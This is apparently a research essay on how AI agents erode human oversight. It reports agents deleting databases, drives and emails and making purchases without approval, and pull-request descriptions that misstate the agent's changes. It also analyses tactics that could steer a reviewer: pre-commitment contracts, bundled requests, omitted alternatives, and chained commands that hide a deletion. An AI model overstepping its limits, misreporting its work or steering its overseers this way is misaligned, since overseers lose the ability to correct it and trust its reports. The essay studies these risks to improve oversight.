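The table sorts some of the documented acts by how they affect the user's remaining choices. The simulated acts come from AuthorizationBench, and Wang and colleagues describe most of the others.

| What the agent did | Effect on the options |
|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache | Destroyed. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed |
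| An agent exploring a booking service removed another member from a waiting list | Destroyed, for someone who had never used the agent. It could not restore the place |
| An agent posted a user's sensitive code on a forum (simulated) | Destroyed. Deleting the post would not make readers forget it |
| Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database | Made costlier. The rollback worked, though the agent had said it would not |
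| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | Made costlier. The user could still buy others, but had already paid |
| OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails | Destroyed or made costlier, depending on which account is right |
| An agent looking for a sales target read a private finance file (simulated) | Left open, though it invaded someone's privacy |

Similar acts can belong in different rows. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's live database, but he could still restore his data because a usable copy survived. A programming agent from the company Cursor, working for a firm called PocketOS, also deleted a live database, along with every backup on the same storage volume, in about nine seconds. It used an access key that someone had issued for managing web addresses but that also allowed it to delete live data. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can add a way to undo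 an action afterward, because reversal depends on what the action left intact.

It is hard to say what share of oversteps remove a user's options. Of the 1,315 oversteps in AuthorizationBench, 481 occurred in tasks where the forbidden act would do no direct harm, and many of those probably left the user's choices as they were. The other 834, about 12% of all runs, occurred in tasks where the act would do direct harm. Direct harm includes destroyed files and committed money, but also leaked information and breaches of law, which may not remove options, so the 12% figure does not measure lost options.

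Wang and colleagues found that the people affected had no effective way to repair the damage in 20 of the 242 recorded incidents where the agent led, or 8%. The true share could be higher or lower, because news reports often leave out whether anyone recovered the data or the money, and databases of harm tend to overrepresent the worst cases.

### Acting early on purpose

None of these studies shows an agent acting early in order to limit its reviewer's choices, and their methods could not have detected that intent. Zhang and colleagues' judge checked whether an agent had done one of the listed acts, and the rules in OverEager-Gen and SNARE detect commands and file changes. Wang and colleagues chose to code what their sources reported rather than infer intentions.

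In 214 AuthorizationBench runs, the agent overstepped first and asked later. It may have done so as a strategy, but it may also have misread its instructions and then asked about something else, or noticed the problem only after it had acted.

Researchers could test whether agents act early out of carelessness or to get round the reviewer by giving them the same task and varying what they know about the reviewer. Some agents would learn that the reviewer is likely to approve a certain step, and others that the reviewer is likely to refuse it. Agents that overlook the need for approval should act early about equally often in both conditions, while agents trying to get round the reviewer should act early more often when they expect a refusal. Without evidence of such a difference, carelessness explains the documented cases at least as well as intent does.

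## Promises and contracts that bind the overseer

If an agent signs with one supplier before the manager has decided, the firm can still choose another, but it may have to pay to switch. This is an example of *pre-commitment*.

The idea comes from bargaining theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling showed that a party can gain by attaching a penalty to backing down, as long as the other side knows about it. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller. Any price above $16,000 would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can't expect a higher price and does well to accept $16,000.

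Schelling's house buyer, who bets that they won't pay above a set price, could lose the house or the bet if the seller refuses to lower the price. That risk gives a human bargainer a reason to keep the penalty for backing out small. An AI agent that signs a contract for a firm may have no such reason, because it is scored on installing a system quickly and the overseer bears the cost of cancelling.

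### The cost of leaving supplier A

Suppose the agent signs with supplier A, and the firm must pay a fee worth 40 points if it leaves.

| Option | Value before signing | Value after signing with A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system | 50 | 10 |
| Quick move to supplier C | 30 | −10 |
| Move to supplier A | 60 | 60 |
| Move to supplier B | 80 | 40 |
| Trial of supplier B | 85 | 45 |

A manager who knows all this chooses A and ends up 25 points worse off than if they had chosen the trial before the agent signed. In the earlier example, where the agent cancelled the old contract, a well-informed manager could switch to supplier B and lose only 5 points. Information helps less here because the manager already knows about the options that were better, and the fee has made them worse than A.

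Let *k* be the cost of leaving. The manager leaves A for the trial if:

85 − k > 60

The manager therefore leaves and loses *k* if the fee *k* is below the threshold of 25. With a higher fee, the manager stays and loses 25, however large the fee is. Supplier C, the agent's favourite, is worth 30, so holding the manager to C would take a fee of more than 55. With a fee of 40, the manager would leave C for the trial, which would be worth 45 after the fee.

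A manager who doesn't know about the fee does even worse. They choose the trial, the firm pays the 40, and the result is worth 45 instead of the 60 they would have had with A.

A cost has this effect only if the firm incurs it by leaving. If the agent instead wastes 40 points on a consultant's report about supplier A, every option, including A, is worth 40 points less, so the manager still picks the trial. The firm loses 40 points instead of 25, but the manager keeps the choice.

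Suppliers often give something in return for a commitment. A discount worth 10 points would raise A's value to 70 and reduce the manager's loss to 15. The contract would be a good deal for a manager who already wanted A. The problem is that the agent decided for the manager whether the discount was worth the lost flexibility.

### When a contract binds the firm

The fee matters only if the firm owes it. If a human employee had agreed to the fee, that would depend on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In the United States this law consists mostly of court decisions, which the American Law Institute summarised in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts and legislatures widely treat the *Restatement* as an authoritative reference, according to *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues. The *principal* is the person or firm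 that delegates, and the *third party* is whoever the agent deals with, such as supplier A.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal tells or shows the agent, and includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. If so, the boss has to pay, even after regretting such a broad instruction.

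An employee who is told to propose a new booking system has no actual authority to buy one. If the instruction is to "sort out the booking system", it is less clear whether the employee may buy one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the law sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal what an instruction means, although too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

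*Apparent authority* protects the third party. It exists when something the principal said or did leads the third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. If the firm has told supplier A that an employee handles its software contracts, a private instruction not to sign doesn't release the firm unless A knew about it. Employees can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorized. But if the firm learns that A is relying on an unauthorized contract and says nothing while A spends money on the installation, it may lose the right to object.

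If the employee had neither kind of authority, the firm can generally disown the contract. Supplier A can then usually claim its losses from the employee, because anyone who signs for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority.

Desai and Riedl explain why the law doesn't simply let principals decide afterwards whether to honor their agents' contracts. Firms would keep the profitable ones and disown the rest, and no supplier could rely on anyone's agent.

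### Accepting a contract afterwards

A principal can also adopt an unauthorized contract after it is made, which is called *ratification*. The law then treats the contract as if the principal had authorized it from the start. A manager might ratify in writing, or by using the system that supplier A has installed.

Ratification doesn't bind a manager who didn't realise they lacked important facts, such as the existence of an exit fee. But a manager who knows they haven't read the terms and approves anyway takes the risk of what the terms contain.

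The manager must also ratify the whole transaction or none of it. If the employee agreed to buy A's software with three years of support, the manager can't keep the software and refuse the support.

Ratification has no effect once the third party has said it is withdrawing, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the third party to the deal would be unfair. For example, if an employee agrees without authority to sell the firm's warehouse and the warehouse then burns down, the firm can't make the buyer pay by ratifying the sale. Ratification also fails after a fixed date that settles the third party's rights. A manager who likes an unauthorized deal therefore can't wait indefinitely to see how it turns out.

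The table applies these rules to a human employee who signs with supplier A.

| What happened | Can the firm disown the contract? |
|---|---|
| The manager told the employee to choose a supplier and sign | No. The employee had actual authority |
| The manager asked only for a proposal, but the firm had told A that this employee signs its software contracts | Usually not. The employee had apparent authority |
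| The manager asked only for a proposal, and A relied on the employee's own claim to have authority | Yes, unless the firm later ratifies |
| A knew that the manager still had to approve | Yes, unless the firm later ratifies |
| The employee had no authority, but the manager read the terms and began using A's system | No. The manager ratified by conduct |

In practice the manager may not know which row applies. Suppose a court would make the firm pay the 40 with probability *q*, and disputing the contract loses the firm 5 points whoever wins. Leaving for the trial is then worth 85 − 5 − 40*q* on average, which is better than staying with A at 60 only if *q* is below 0.5. A contract can therefore hold the manager to A even when a court might not enforce it.

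### When the agent is software

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe supplier A anything. It also has no money to pay for a broken promise. Under the *Restatement*, computer programs are "at present" treated as instruments of the people who use them, and Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for a different rule later.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule should change. Kolt cites some who would treat a computer like a human agent when a firm uses it like one, and others who think this would only add confusion. A possible compromise is to apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law is least useful for the most autonomous systems, because a principal can escape responsibility for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

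This disagreement could affect whether the firm owes the fee. If courts treat the agent as an instrument, the contract looks like the firm's own act, and the firm can't escape it just by showing that the software exceeded its instructions. It would need another defence, such as that A knew the order was a mistake. If courts borrow the rules on authority instead, the firm has a better chance of disowning the contract, and A has no employee to sue for its losses. The absence of human review is not enough by itself to release the firm, because nearly all US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

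Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law to identify problems but does not want to apply it directly to software. They disagree about the remedies. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will be enough, since AI agents don't by default care about money or freedom and may work too fast for people to monitor. Kolt proposes better records of what agents do, and liability for the companies and users best placed to prevent or repair harm.

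Desai and Riedl have more confidence in the systems that already support online shopping. They imagine Marla, a historian who asks an agent to get references on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. For smaller purchases, Marla can ask her bank to alert her to transactions over $250. She can also contest a payment afterwards through a *chargeback*, in which the card company reverses it.

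Sellers can also refuse to deal with an AI company whose agents cause too many returns. Desai and Riedl cite a preliminary injunction that Amazon won in March 2026 against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site without disclosing that it was an agent.

These protections work best for card purchases. A contract with supplier A might require no payment on signing and charge the firm only if it leaves, so signing could stay within any spending limit and trigger no alert. A chargeback can return a payment, but it doesn't cancel the contract.

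Desai and Riedl also accuse Kolt of endorsing tools to monitor agents and then saying that monitoring is impossible. In the published article, Kolt takes the more moderate view that human monitoring is not enough on its own and that logs and identifiers for agents would help. They disagree mostly about how far existing commercial systems can monitor agents.

Cheong and colleagues say that it may be unclear who the principal is in the first place. In human agency, one person delegates to another, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user who wrote the request. Users can't see or change most of what the others have done.

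The same customer can also have different roles in different transactions. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of someone who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. In law, the customer is at best a third party dealing with the airline, even though the agent seems to be working for them.

### Promises that companies had to keep

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot's answer to a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to a page linked from the answer, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and later applied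 for the reduction, but Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Desai and Riedl think this argument is a predictable result of treating software as an agent in law, and that courts should not encourage it.

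The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless in giving Moffatt false information, and ordered it to compensate Moffatt for relying on it. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract. The chatbot only answered questions, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, the company had to pay for a promise that nobody there had approved, and an overseer could be in the same position after an agent makes an offer to a customer.

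Sellers sometimes honour such offers even when no court has ordered them to. Desai and Riedl mention a 2026 New York Times report on an online business whose chief executive used AI tools for advertising and customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. A court might let a seller refuse an obviously mistaken price, but the seller would still have to deal with angry customers. Backing out of a commitment can therefore do a seller much more harm than the legal penalty.

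Purchases raise the same question. OpenAI had said that its Operator agent would ask before any significant or irreversible action, but in 2025 it bought $31 eggs for a Washington Post reporter without asking. His card company notified him of the charge, and Desai and Riedl note that this gave him a chance to cancel the order or contest the charge. He could have had the money back, but it would have taken some time and a dispute.

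In the same year, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. People persuaded it to sell goods at a loss, and it stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks. Anthropic could accept the losses as part of an experiment, but a shopkeeper would have had to find buyers for the cubes.

These cases show that AI systems can create obligations their operators never approved, but not how often this happens.

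### Commitments without a contract

An agent can make a decision harder to reverse without signing a contract. Cheong and colleagues point out that agents send confirmations, place holds and make statements on a user's behalf, which other people then rely on. If the booking agent tells customers that the new system will open on 1 June, the manager can still postpone it, but some customers may already have changed their plans.

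Scheduled jobs have a similar but delayed effect. Suppose the agent schedules that announcement for Friday night. Until then, the manager can easily cancel it, but may not know about the deadline. Afterwards, someone has to write to every customer with a correction.

An agent's action can also become harder to undo gradually, as other people build on it. Suppose an agent changes the format of the firm's sales data without asking. The manager prefers the old format by 10 points, and restoring it on Monday would take 2 points of work. Each report that colleagues build on the new format adds 3 points of rework. After two reports, restoring the old format takes 8 points of work and is still worth doing. After a third, it takes 11, so the manager leaves the new format in place. The colleagues did nothing wrong and may not have known that the change still needed review.

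Agents can also create other agents to do part of a task, as Kolt notes of AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. A manager who wants to stop the work may have to find and stop these too. A human agent may normally delegate to a *subagent* only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares forgotten AI agents to space junk, which stays in orbit after its owners lose interest and can collide with working satellites.

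### Whether agents commit on purpose

There is very little evidence that AI agents make commitments to limit their overseers' choices. In the cases above, the software could have made its promises and purchases by mistake. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue their own interests, and thinks harm often comes from incompetence.

An agent can also serve the interests of someone other than its overseer. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, which examined 23 language models that recommended products. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. Some of this behaviour followed instructions that a company can give a model without the user seeing them. The study is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether agents prefer deals that are hard to leave.

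Researchers could test whether agents use contracts to limit a manager's choices by offering an agent two contracts with the same supplier, price and service. The firm could cancel one for free and the other only for a large fee. A careful agent should choose the first. If agents chose the second more often when they expected the manager to reject the supplier, that would be evidence of strategic commitment. The prices would have to match, because a discount would give an honest agent a good reason to accept the fee.

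## Bundled approvals and missing alternatives

An agent can get supplier C approved without cancelling or signing anything by putting C in the same request as something the manager needs (*bundling*) or by leaving the better suppliers out of its report (*omission*). In both cases, the firm's records will show that the manager reviewed and approved a request.

### Omnibus bills and riders

Legislatures commonly bundle decisions. An *omnibus bill* puts many measures, often on unrelated subjects, into one document that members accept or reject in a single vote. A *rider* is a provision that a legislator adds to a bill on another subject, often because it would fail on its own.

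The US Congress has to pass twelve spending bills a year to fund the federal government, and it often combines several of them into one late in the year. This saves time, but members have less chance to examine the contents, and anyone who wants to vote against one provision has to vote against all the others. Parts of the government may shut down if the bill fails, so a member may vote for a provision they dislike.

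The same thing can happen in the booking example. Suppose the firm's customer database, which works with every booking system, has a security flaw. Fixing the flaw is worth 30 points whichever system the firm uses.

| Booking system | Value without the fix | Value with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system | 50 | 80 |
| Quick move to supplier C | 30 | 60 |
| Move to supplier A | 60 | 90 |
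| Move to supplier B | 80 | 110 |
| Trial of supplier B | 85 | 115 |

The agent submits a single request to fix the flaw and move to supplier C. If the manager refuses, the firm keeps its current system with the flaw, an outcome worth 50 points. The package is worth 60, so the manager approves it, although the fix with the trial would be worth 115. The fix with the current system would be worth 80, so adding C loses 20 points even for a manager who has never heard of the trial.

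Let *s* be the value of the part the manager wants, *c* the value of the part they don't, and *f* the fallback. The package passes if:

c + s > f

The agent can therefore get supplier C approved by bundling it with anything worth more than 20 points. In the setter model, C could pass only if the fallback was bad. Here the fallback is the current system, which is still worth 50, but the fix makes up for C's shortfall.

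The manager can ask the agent to submit the fix separately, but this takes time. If the flaw loses the firm 5 points a day, asking is worthwhile as long as the fix comes back within four days. If it loses 40 points a day, half a day's delay cancels the gain. An agent can therefore attach something to an urgent measure most easily. A manager who knows about the trial is in a much stronger position, because the trial is worth 85 even if nobody fixes the flaw.

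### When the parts belong together

Some changes have to be approved together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three changes to a program. The first adjusts how much detail the program writes to its log, the second replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list of storage options, and the third changes the default option from "local" to "sqlite". If a reviewer accepted only one of the two storage changes, the default would not be in the list and the program would fail to load. The reviewer can refuse the logging change without breaking anything.

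It isn't always easy to tell which parts depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that splits an agent's code change into steps and checks after each one that the program's tests still load, which is a weaker requirement than passing them. They compared it with four other splitting methods on 131 changes. Between 20.6% and 37.4% of those methods' results, depending on the method, included at least one step that left the code unable to run. But the check is simple, so a reviewer who doubts that two parts belong together can often have someone try one without the other.

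A compromise may also work only if all of it is approved. Suppose the sales team wants online booking, which is worth 30 points to sales and −10 to the front desk. The front desk wants shorter opening hours, which are worth 30 points to the front desk and −10 to sales. If each team can block a change, neither proposal passes on its own. Together they leave each team 20 points better off, but if a manager approved only one, the deal would fall through. Two teams can also agree at someone else's expense. If the package leaves the accounts team 50 points worse off, the firm as a whole is 10 points worse off.

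Bundling can also save effort. A reviewer can approve forty spelling corrections at once instead of one at a time, and they give up little if they can still reject individual corrections.

None of this justifies putting the security fix and the choice of supplier C in the same request. The fix works with any system, nobody agreed to it in exchange for choosing C, and the manager could easily read two requests.

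### Small approvals that add up

The opposite problem arises when a reviewer approves many small steps without considering their combined result. This can happen to a group even when each member votes sensibly. Suppose three directors vote separately on a new booking system, a new website and new phones. The first wants the booking system and the website, the second wants the booking system and the phones, and the third wants the website and the phones. Each purchase gets two of the three votes, so the firm buys everything, though no director wanted all three.

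Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that when people vote separately on three proposals, the winning combination can be the one the fewest voters chose. The paper includes a real case from California in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

Even a single manager can misjudge a series of requests if each one looks harmless and the harm appears only in the total. Suppose the agent asks to move the firm's customers to supplier C one group at a time. Each move seems worth 1 point to a manager who thinks only about that group. But each move also takes 4 points off the value of the whole arrangement, because staff have to keep two sets of records consistent, so the firm loses 3 points each time. After seven approvals, its position has fallen from 50 to 29, and a full move to C, worth 30, now looks like an improvement, though the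 manager would have refused it at the start.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that agent oversight has a general weakness. People describe what they want as a task, but software asks for permission one operation at a time, and the harm comes from the outcome. An approval record might list 47 approvals without showing what outcome they lead to.

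The argument that small approvals can add up to a bad outcome is plausible, but the cases Huang uses are better evidence that agents ignore limits. Lemkin's agent deleted a database and Yue's deleted an inbox, after both had told their agents not to act without permission. Neither had approved a long series of steps that turned out badly in combination.

Huang points to tools that ask users to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. This deals with splitting because the reviewer considers the whole course of action at once, but it also puts many decisions into one approval.

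### Plans, code changes and chained commands

A plan is the most common bundle in an agent's work. If an agent proposes to back up the customer data, compare suppliers, cancel the old contract and install a new system, a manager who approves the plan also approves the cancellation. The manager can ask for changes, so approving a plan is less restrictive than voting on an omnibus bill, but they have to notice the cancellation first.

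Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat the plan as "a faithful proxy" for what the agent does. One developer looked at the plan, mentioned anything they disliked and ignored the agent's intermediate steps. Another had adopted a sequence of documents, from requirements to a list of tasks, that the agent was supposed to follow blindly. This developer found it impossible to watch and criticise every step and still work quickly.

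The agents that researchers have tested often don't follow their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out using ordinary agent software. A run counted as faithful only if every step the researchers could check happened in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 25% of runs passed on programming tasks, and 42% to 68% passed on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

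Runs with longer plans were less often faithful. When the model Qwen3.6 worked on programming tasks, the share of faithful runs fell from 48% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans with eight to ten steps.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which programming agents tried to fix bugs, in most cases with a plan to follow. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Nothing forced the agents to comply, and compliance varied by model. For example, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely added to the plan but often omitted or reordered parts of it. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and helped it fix more bugs.

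No person negotiated or approved the plan in either study, and several of the models were fairly small. Oota and colleagues' test of order is also strict, since one missed step fails the whole run. Departing from a plan can be sensible when the agent discovers something new. Still, a reviewer who approves eight steps shouldn't assume the agent will take exactly those steps.

Large code changes raise a similar difficulty. Jiang and colleagues cite a comparison on a standard set of programming problems in which agents' changes were twice as large as people's. They also cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim, in which participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it as separate groups of related edits.

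Jiang and colleagues gave two other AI agents 453 faulty changes to repair. When the agents also received a version of each change split into steps, with a mark on the step that probably caused the fault, one agent's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. This is only indirect evidence about human reviewers, and the marking may have helped as much as the splitting.

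Refusing one part of a large change can also be tedious. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to correct something, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have altered other parts. A reviewer with a minor objection may decide it isn't worth raising. Several developers avoided the problem by giving agents small tasks they could test separately.

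However, projects accept agents' larger changes less often, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which advises giving agents narrow tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that on average projects merged agents' changes faster than people's, and suggests that the agents' changes may be more limited in scope. Fast merging could also mean less careful review, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers understood what they accepted.

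Sometimes the reviewer doesn't know what is in the bundle. Programmers and agents usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed change with a written description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

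The researchers also classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, so a reviewer relying on it could approve them unknowingly. Their automatic measure caught only 55% of the serious mismatches in a sample they had labelled by hand, so the 1.7% figure is rough. But *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits.

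The smallest bundles are chained commands, where an agent puts several commands on one line so that they run one after another. If a long line runs the program's tests and then deletes everything in a folder, a reviewer who reads just the beginning will think they are approving only the tests.

### Issues that never come up for decision

A pull request can describe every line of code accurately and still omit a simpler way to do the job. Political scientists argued about a similar problem in the 1960s. Some measured power by who got their way in a city's important decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this misses the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this *nondecision-making* and defined it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths,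 institutions and procedures.

In his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl found that a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might instead have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to, which would have left the same record of decisions.

When a manager approves nearly everything an AI agent proposes, the approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may be controlling the manager by leaving out alternatives, or it may be under the manager's control, having learned what the manager will refuse and stopped proposing it. Counting approvals can't distinguish between these because the evidence is in the proposals the agent never made.

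Bachrach and Baratz thought nondecisions could occur without a plot. People may dominate a community without knowing it, simply because nobody has seriously challenged their position. An agent scored on speed could likewise keep slow suppliers out of every report without trying to control the manager.

### Showing the paths an agent did not take

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the residents' price. The teacher checks the agent's steps, sees that the price matches the website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the aquarium, the teacher has to pay a surcharge. Checking the agent's work doesn't help because the teacher doesn't know that residence affects the price.

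The researchers tested whether people judge an agent's result differently when they can also see results it might have reached with other analyses. They recruited 48 non-experts who knew some statistics. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a fight between capuchin monkeys affects the chance of winning it. For each question, the researchers used nine analyses that experts had judged defensible. These differed in choices such as the statistical model and which other factors to adjust for, and their results ranged from positive to negative.

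On one question, each participant saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. On the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just the three with the lowest, median and highest results. The researchers varied the order and the pairing, and told participants that an AI had produced the results. Participants gave their best estimate of the answer before and after seeing the analyses.

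To measure how far a result moved someone, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the result and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 50 and finishes at 34 has moved 24 of the 40 points towards it, which is a weight of 0.6. When participants saw several results, the researchers calculated the weight using the one the participant had moved towards.

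People who saw several analyses gave extreme results less weight (estimated difference −0.28, interval −0.41 to −0.15). In the example, a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.6 would give a final estimate of about 23 instead of 34. Final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine results. But participants hardly widened the range of answers they thought plausible, even though they had just seen that reasonable analyses could disagree about whether an effect was positive or negative.

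Participants took about 138 seconds longer to review several analyses than one, and found the material more demanding, but two-thirds still preferred the version with several. One participant wanted the AI to recommend an analysis but still show the others, in case they disagreed with the recommendation.

After each question, participants said what they would try next. Only six named a specific alternative, either another statistical model or another covariate (a factor the analysis adjusts for). Ten more said in general terms that they would change the model or the covariates, and one of these ten wanted to try a different approach but couldn't think of one. This is the most useful result on omitted alternatives because it suggests that telling reviewers they may ask for alternatives won't help much if they don't know what to ask for.

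Nine analyses had little advantage over three. The weight on extreme results fell by a further 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.10, so there may be no difference. With nine, participants also reported slightly less of the mental effort that helps people learn, but this difference was also uncertain. Each group had only 24 people, and the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. A short, varied sample may give a reviewer most of the benefit, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

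The main result also has limitations. Participants came from one university and the researchers' own networks, and the researchers excluded some outlying weights, which they had not planned to do. More importantly, participants who saw only one analysis always saw an extreme one. If an agent had chosen a middling result, people who saw only that result would have ended up close to the median. An estimate near the median isn't necessarily correct, since neither question had an agreed answer.

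The experiment also dealt with beliefs about data, which a person can revise at any time. But seeing the alternatives afterwards would not have helped the teacher if the tickets were non-refundable. Human experts had already produced the alternatives used in the experiment, whereas an agent asked to produce them might offer three versions of the same idea.

### What agents choose for people

An agent may leave out options because it has a narrower idea of what someone likes than the person does. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied this by taking pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 American users already followed and asking GPT-4o which of the two each user should follow next. One version of the agent had a personal profile of the user, and the other knew nothing about them.

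Both versions favoured popular pages compared with picking from each pair at random, and this effect was more than two and a half times as large for the agent without a profile. However, the personalised agent concentrated more on a few topics. The user had already followed both pages in every pair, so this agent was narrowing interests the user really had.

Matz and colleagues then asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and had agents choose from the same lists. The generic agent again picked more popular items than people did, but its choices were more varied. The personalised agent picked less popular items than people did. It spread its choices across categories about as evenly as people did, but the items were more alike, by a measure that compares their numerical representations. Agents narrowed choices more when they picked one item at a time,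 and when their profile of the person came from earlier choices of the same kind.

The order of the items barely affected how unusual or varied people's own choices were, even when an AI had sorted the list. People could still choose from all 150 items and browse as long as they liked. This suggests that ranking options narrows a person's choice much less than choosing for them does, at least when the list is short enough to browse and the person is interested in the subject. Ranking could matter more for a manager who has to read about 150 suppliers and might well stop after the first five.

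These experiments used only OpenAI's models, and choosing suppliers differs from choosing films because a firm doesn't usually want variety for its own sake. But an agent that knows the manager has mostly bought from large suppliers could leave out a small one the manager would also have liked, much as the personalised agent concentrated on only some of a user's interests.

### Omission and ordinary selection

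No report can include everything, so leaving something out is not in itself a fault. Let *p* be the probability that the manager would prefer an extra option to everything already on the list, *g* the gain if they do, and *t* the value of the time it takes to read about it. The option is worth including if:

p × g > t

Suppose reading about another supplier takes up 1 point's worth of the manager's time. If that supplier has a 1% chance of being 25 points better than the rest, including it is worth only 0.25 points on average, so the agent should leave it out. If the chance is 10%, including it is worth 2.5 points, which is more than the reading time. The agent has to estimate this chance, and its estimate can be wrong if it has misunderstood what the manager wants.

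A useful shortlist therefore leaves out options the manager would probably reject, whereas an agent steering the manager toward supplier C has to leave out ones the manager would probably choose. To check which is happening, a firm can occasionally ask the manager to compare a few omitted options with those in the report. If the manager often prefers the omitted ones, the agent is selecting badly, whatever the reason.

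The reason for an omission is harder to establish. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that somebody covertly suppressed from issues that went unraised because of a general bias in how a community worked. The same confusion is possible with an agent's report. If the agent never found supplier B, it needed to search more. If it found B and dropped it under a rule that favours quick installation, the rule is at fault, and the manager may have written it. In either case, a manager who approves supplier A at 60 loses the same 25 points as if the agent had deliberately hidden the trial.

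The agent's working records can sometimes show whether it left out an option deliberately. The omission was deliberate if they show that the agent priced the trial, expected the manager to prefer it and left it out of the report for that reason. Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code, and Matz and colleagues compared agents' choices with people's, so neither study could have found such evidence.

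## What human reviewers catch

A careful manager could still counter much of what the booking agent does, for instance by refusing to let it cancel the old contract or by asking which suppliers it left out. Researchers have begun to measure how often reviewers catch problems in agents' work. Most of the studies involve programming or web browsing, and they usually test whether people stop a bad action or spot a mistake, not whether people find a better alternative.

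### Approval rates

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an August 2026 figure. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reported a rate of 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. The 3% that users reject may also include many harmless commands they just didn't want.

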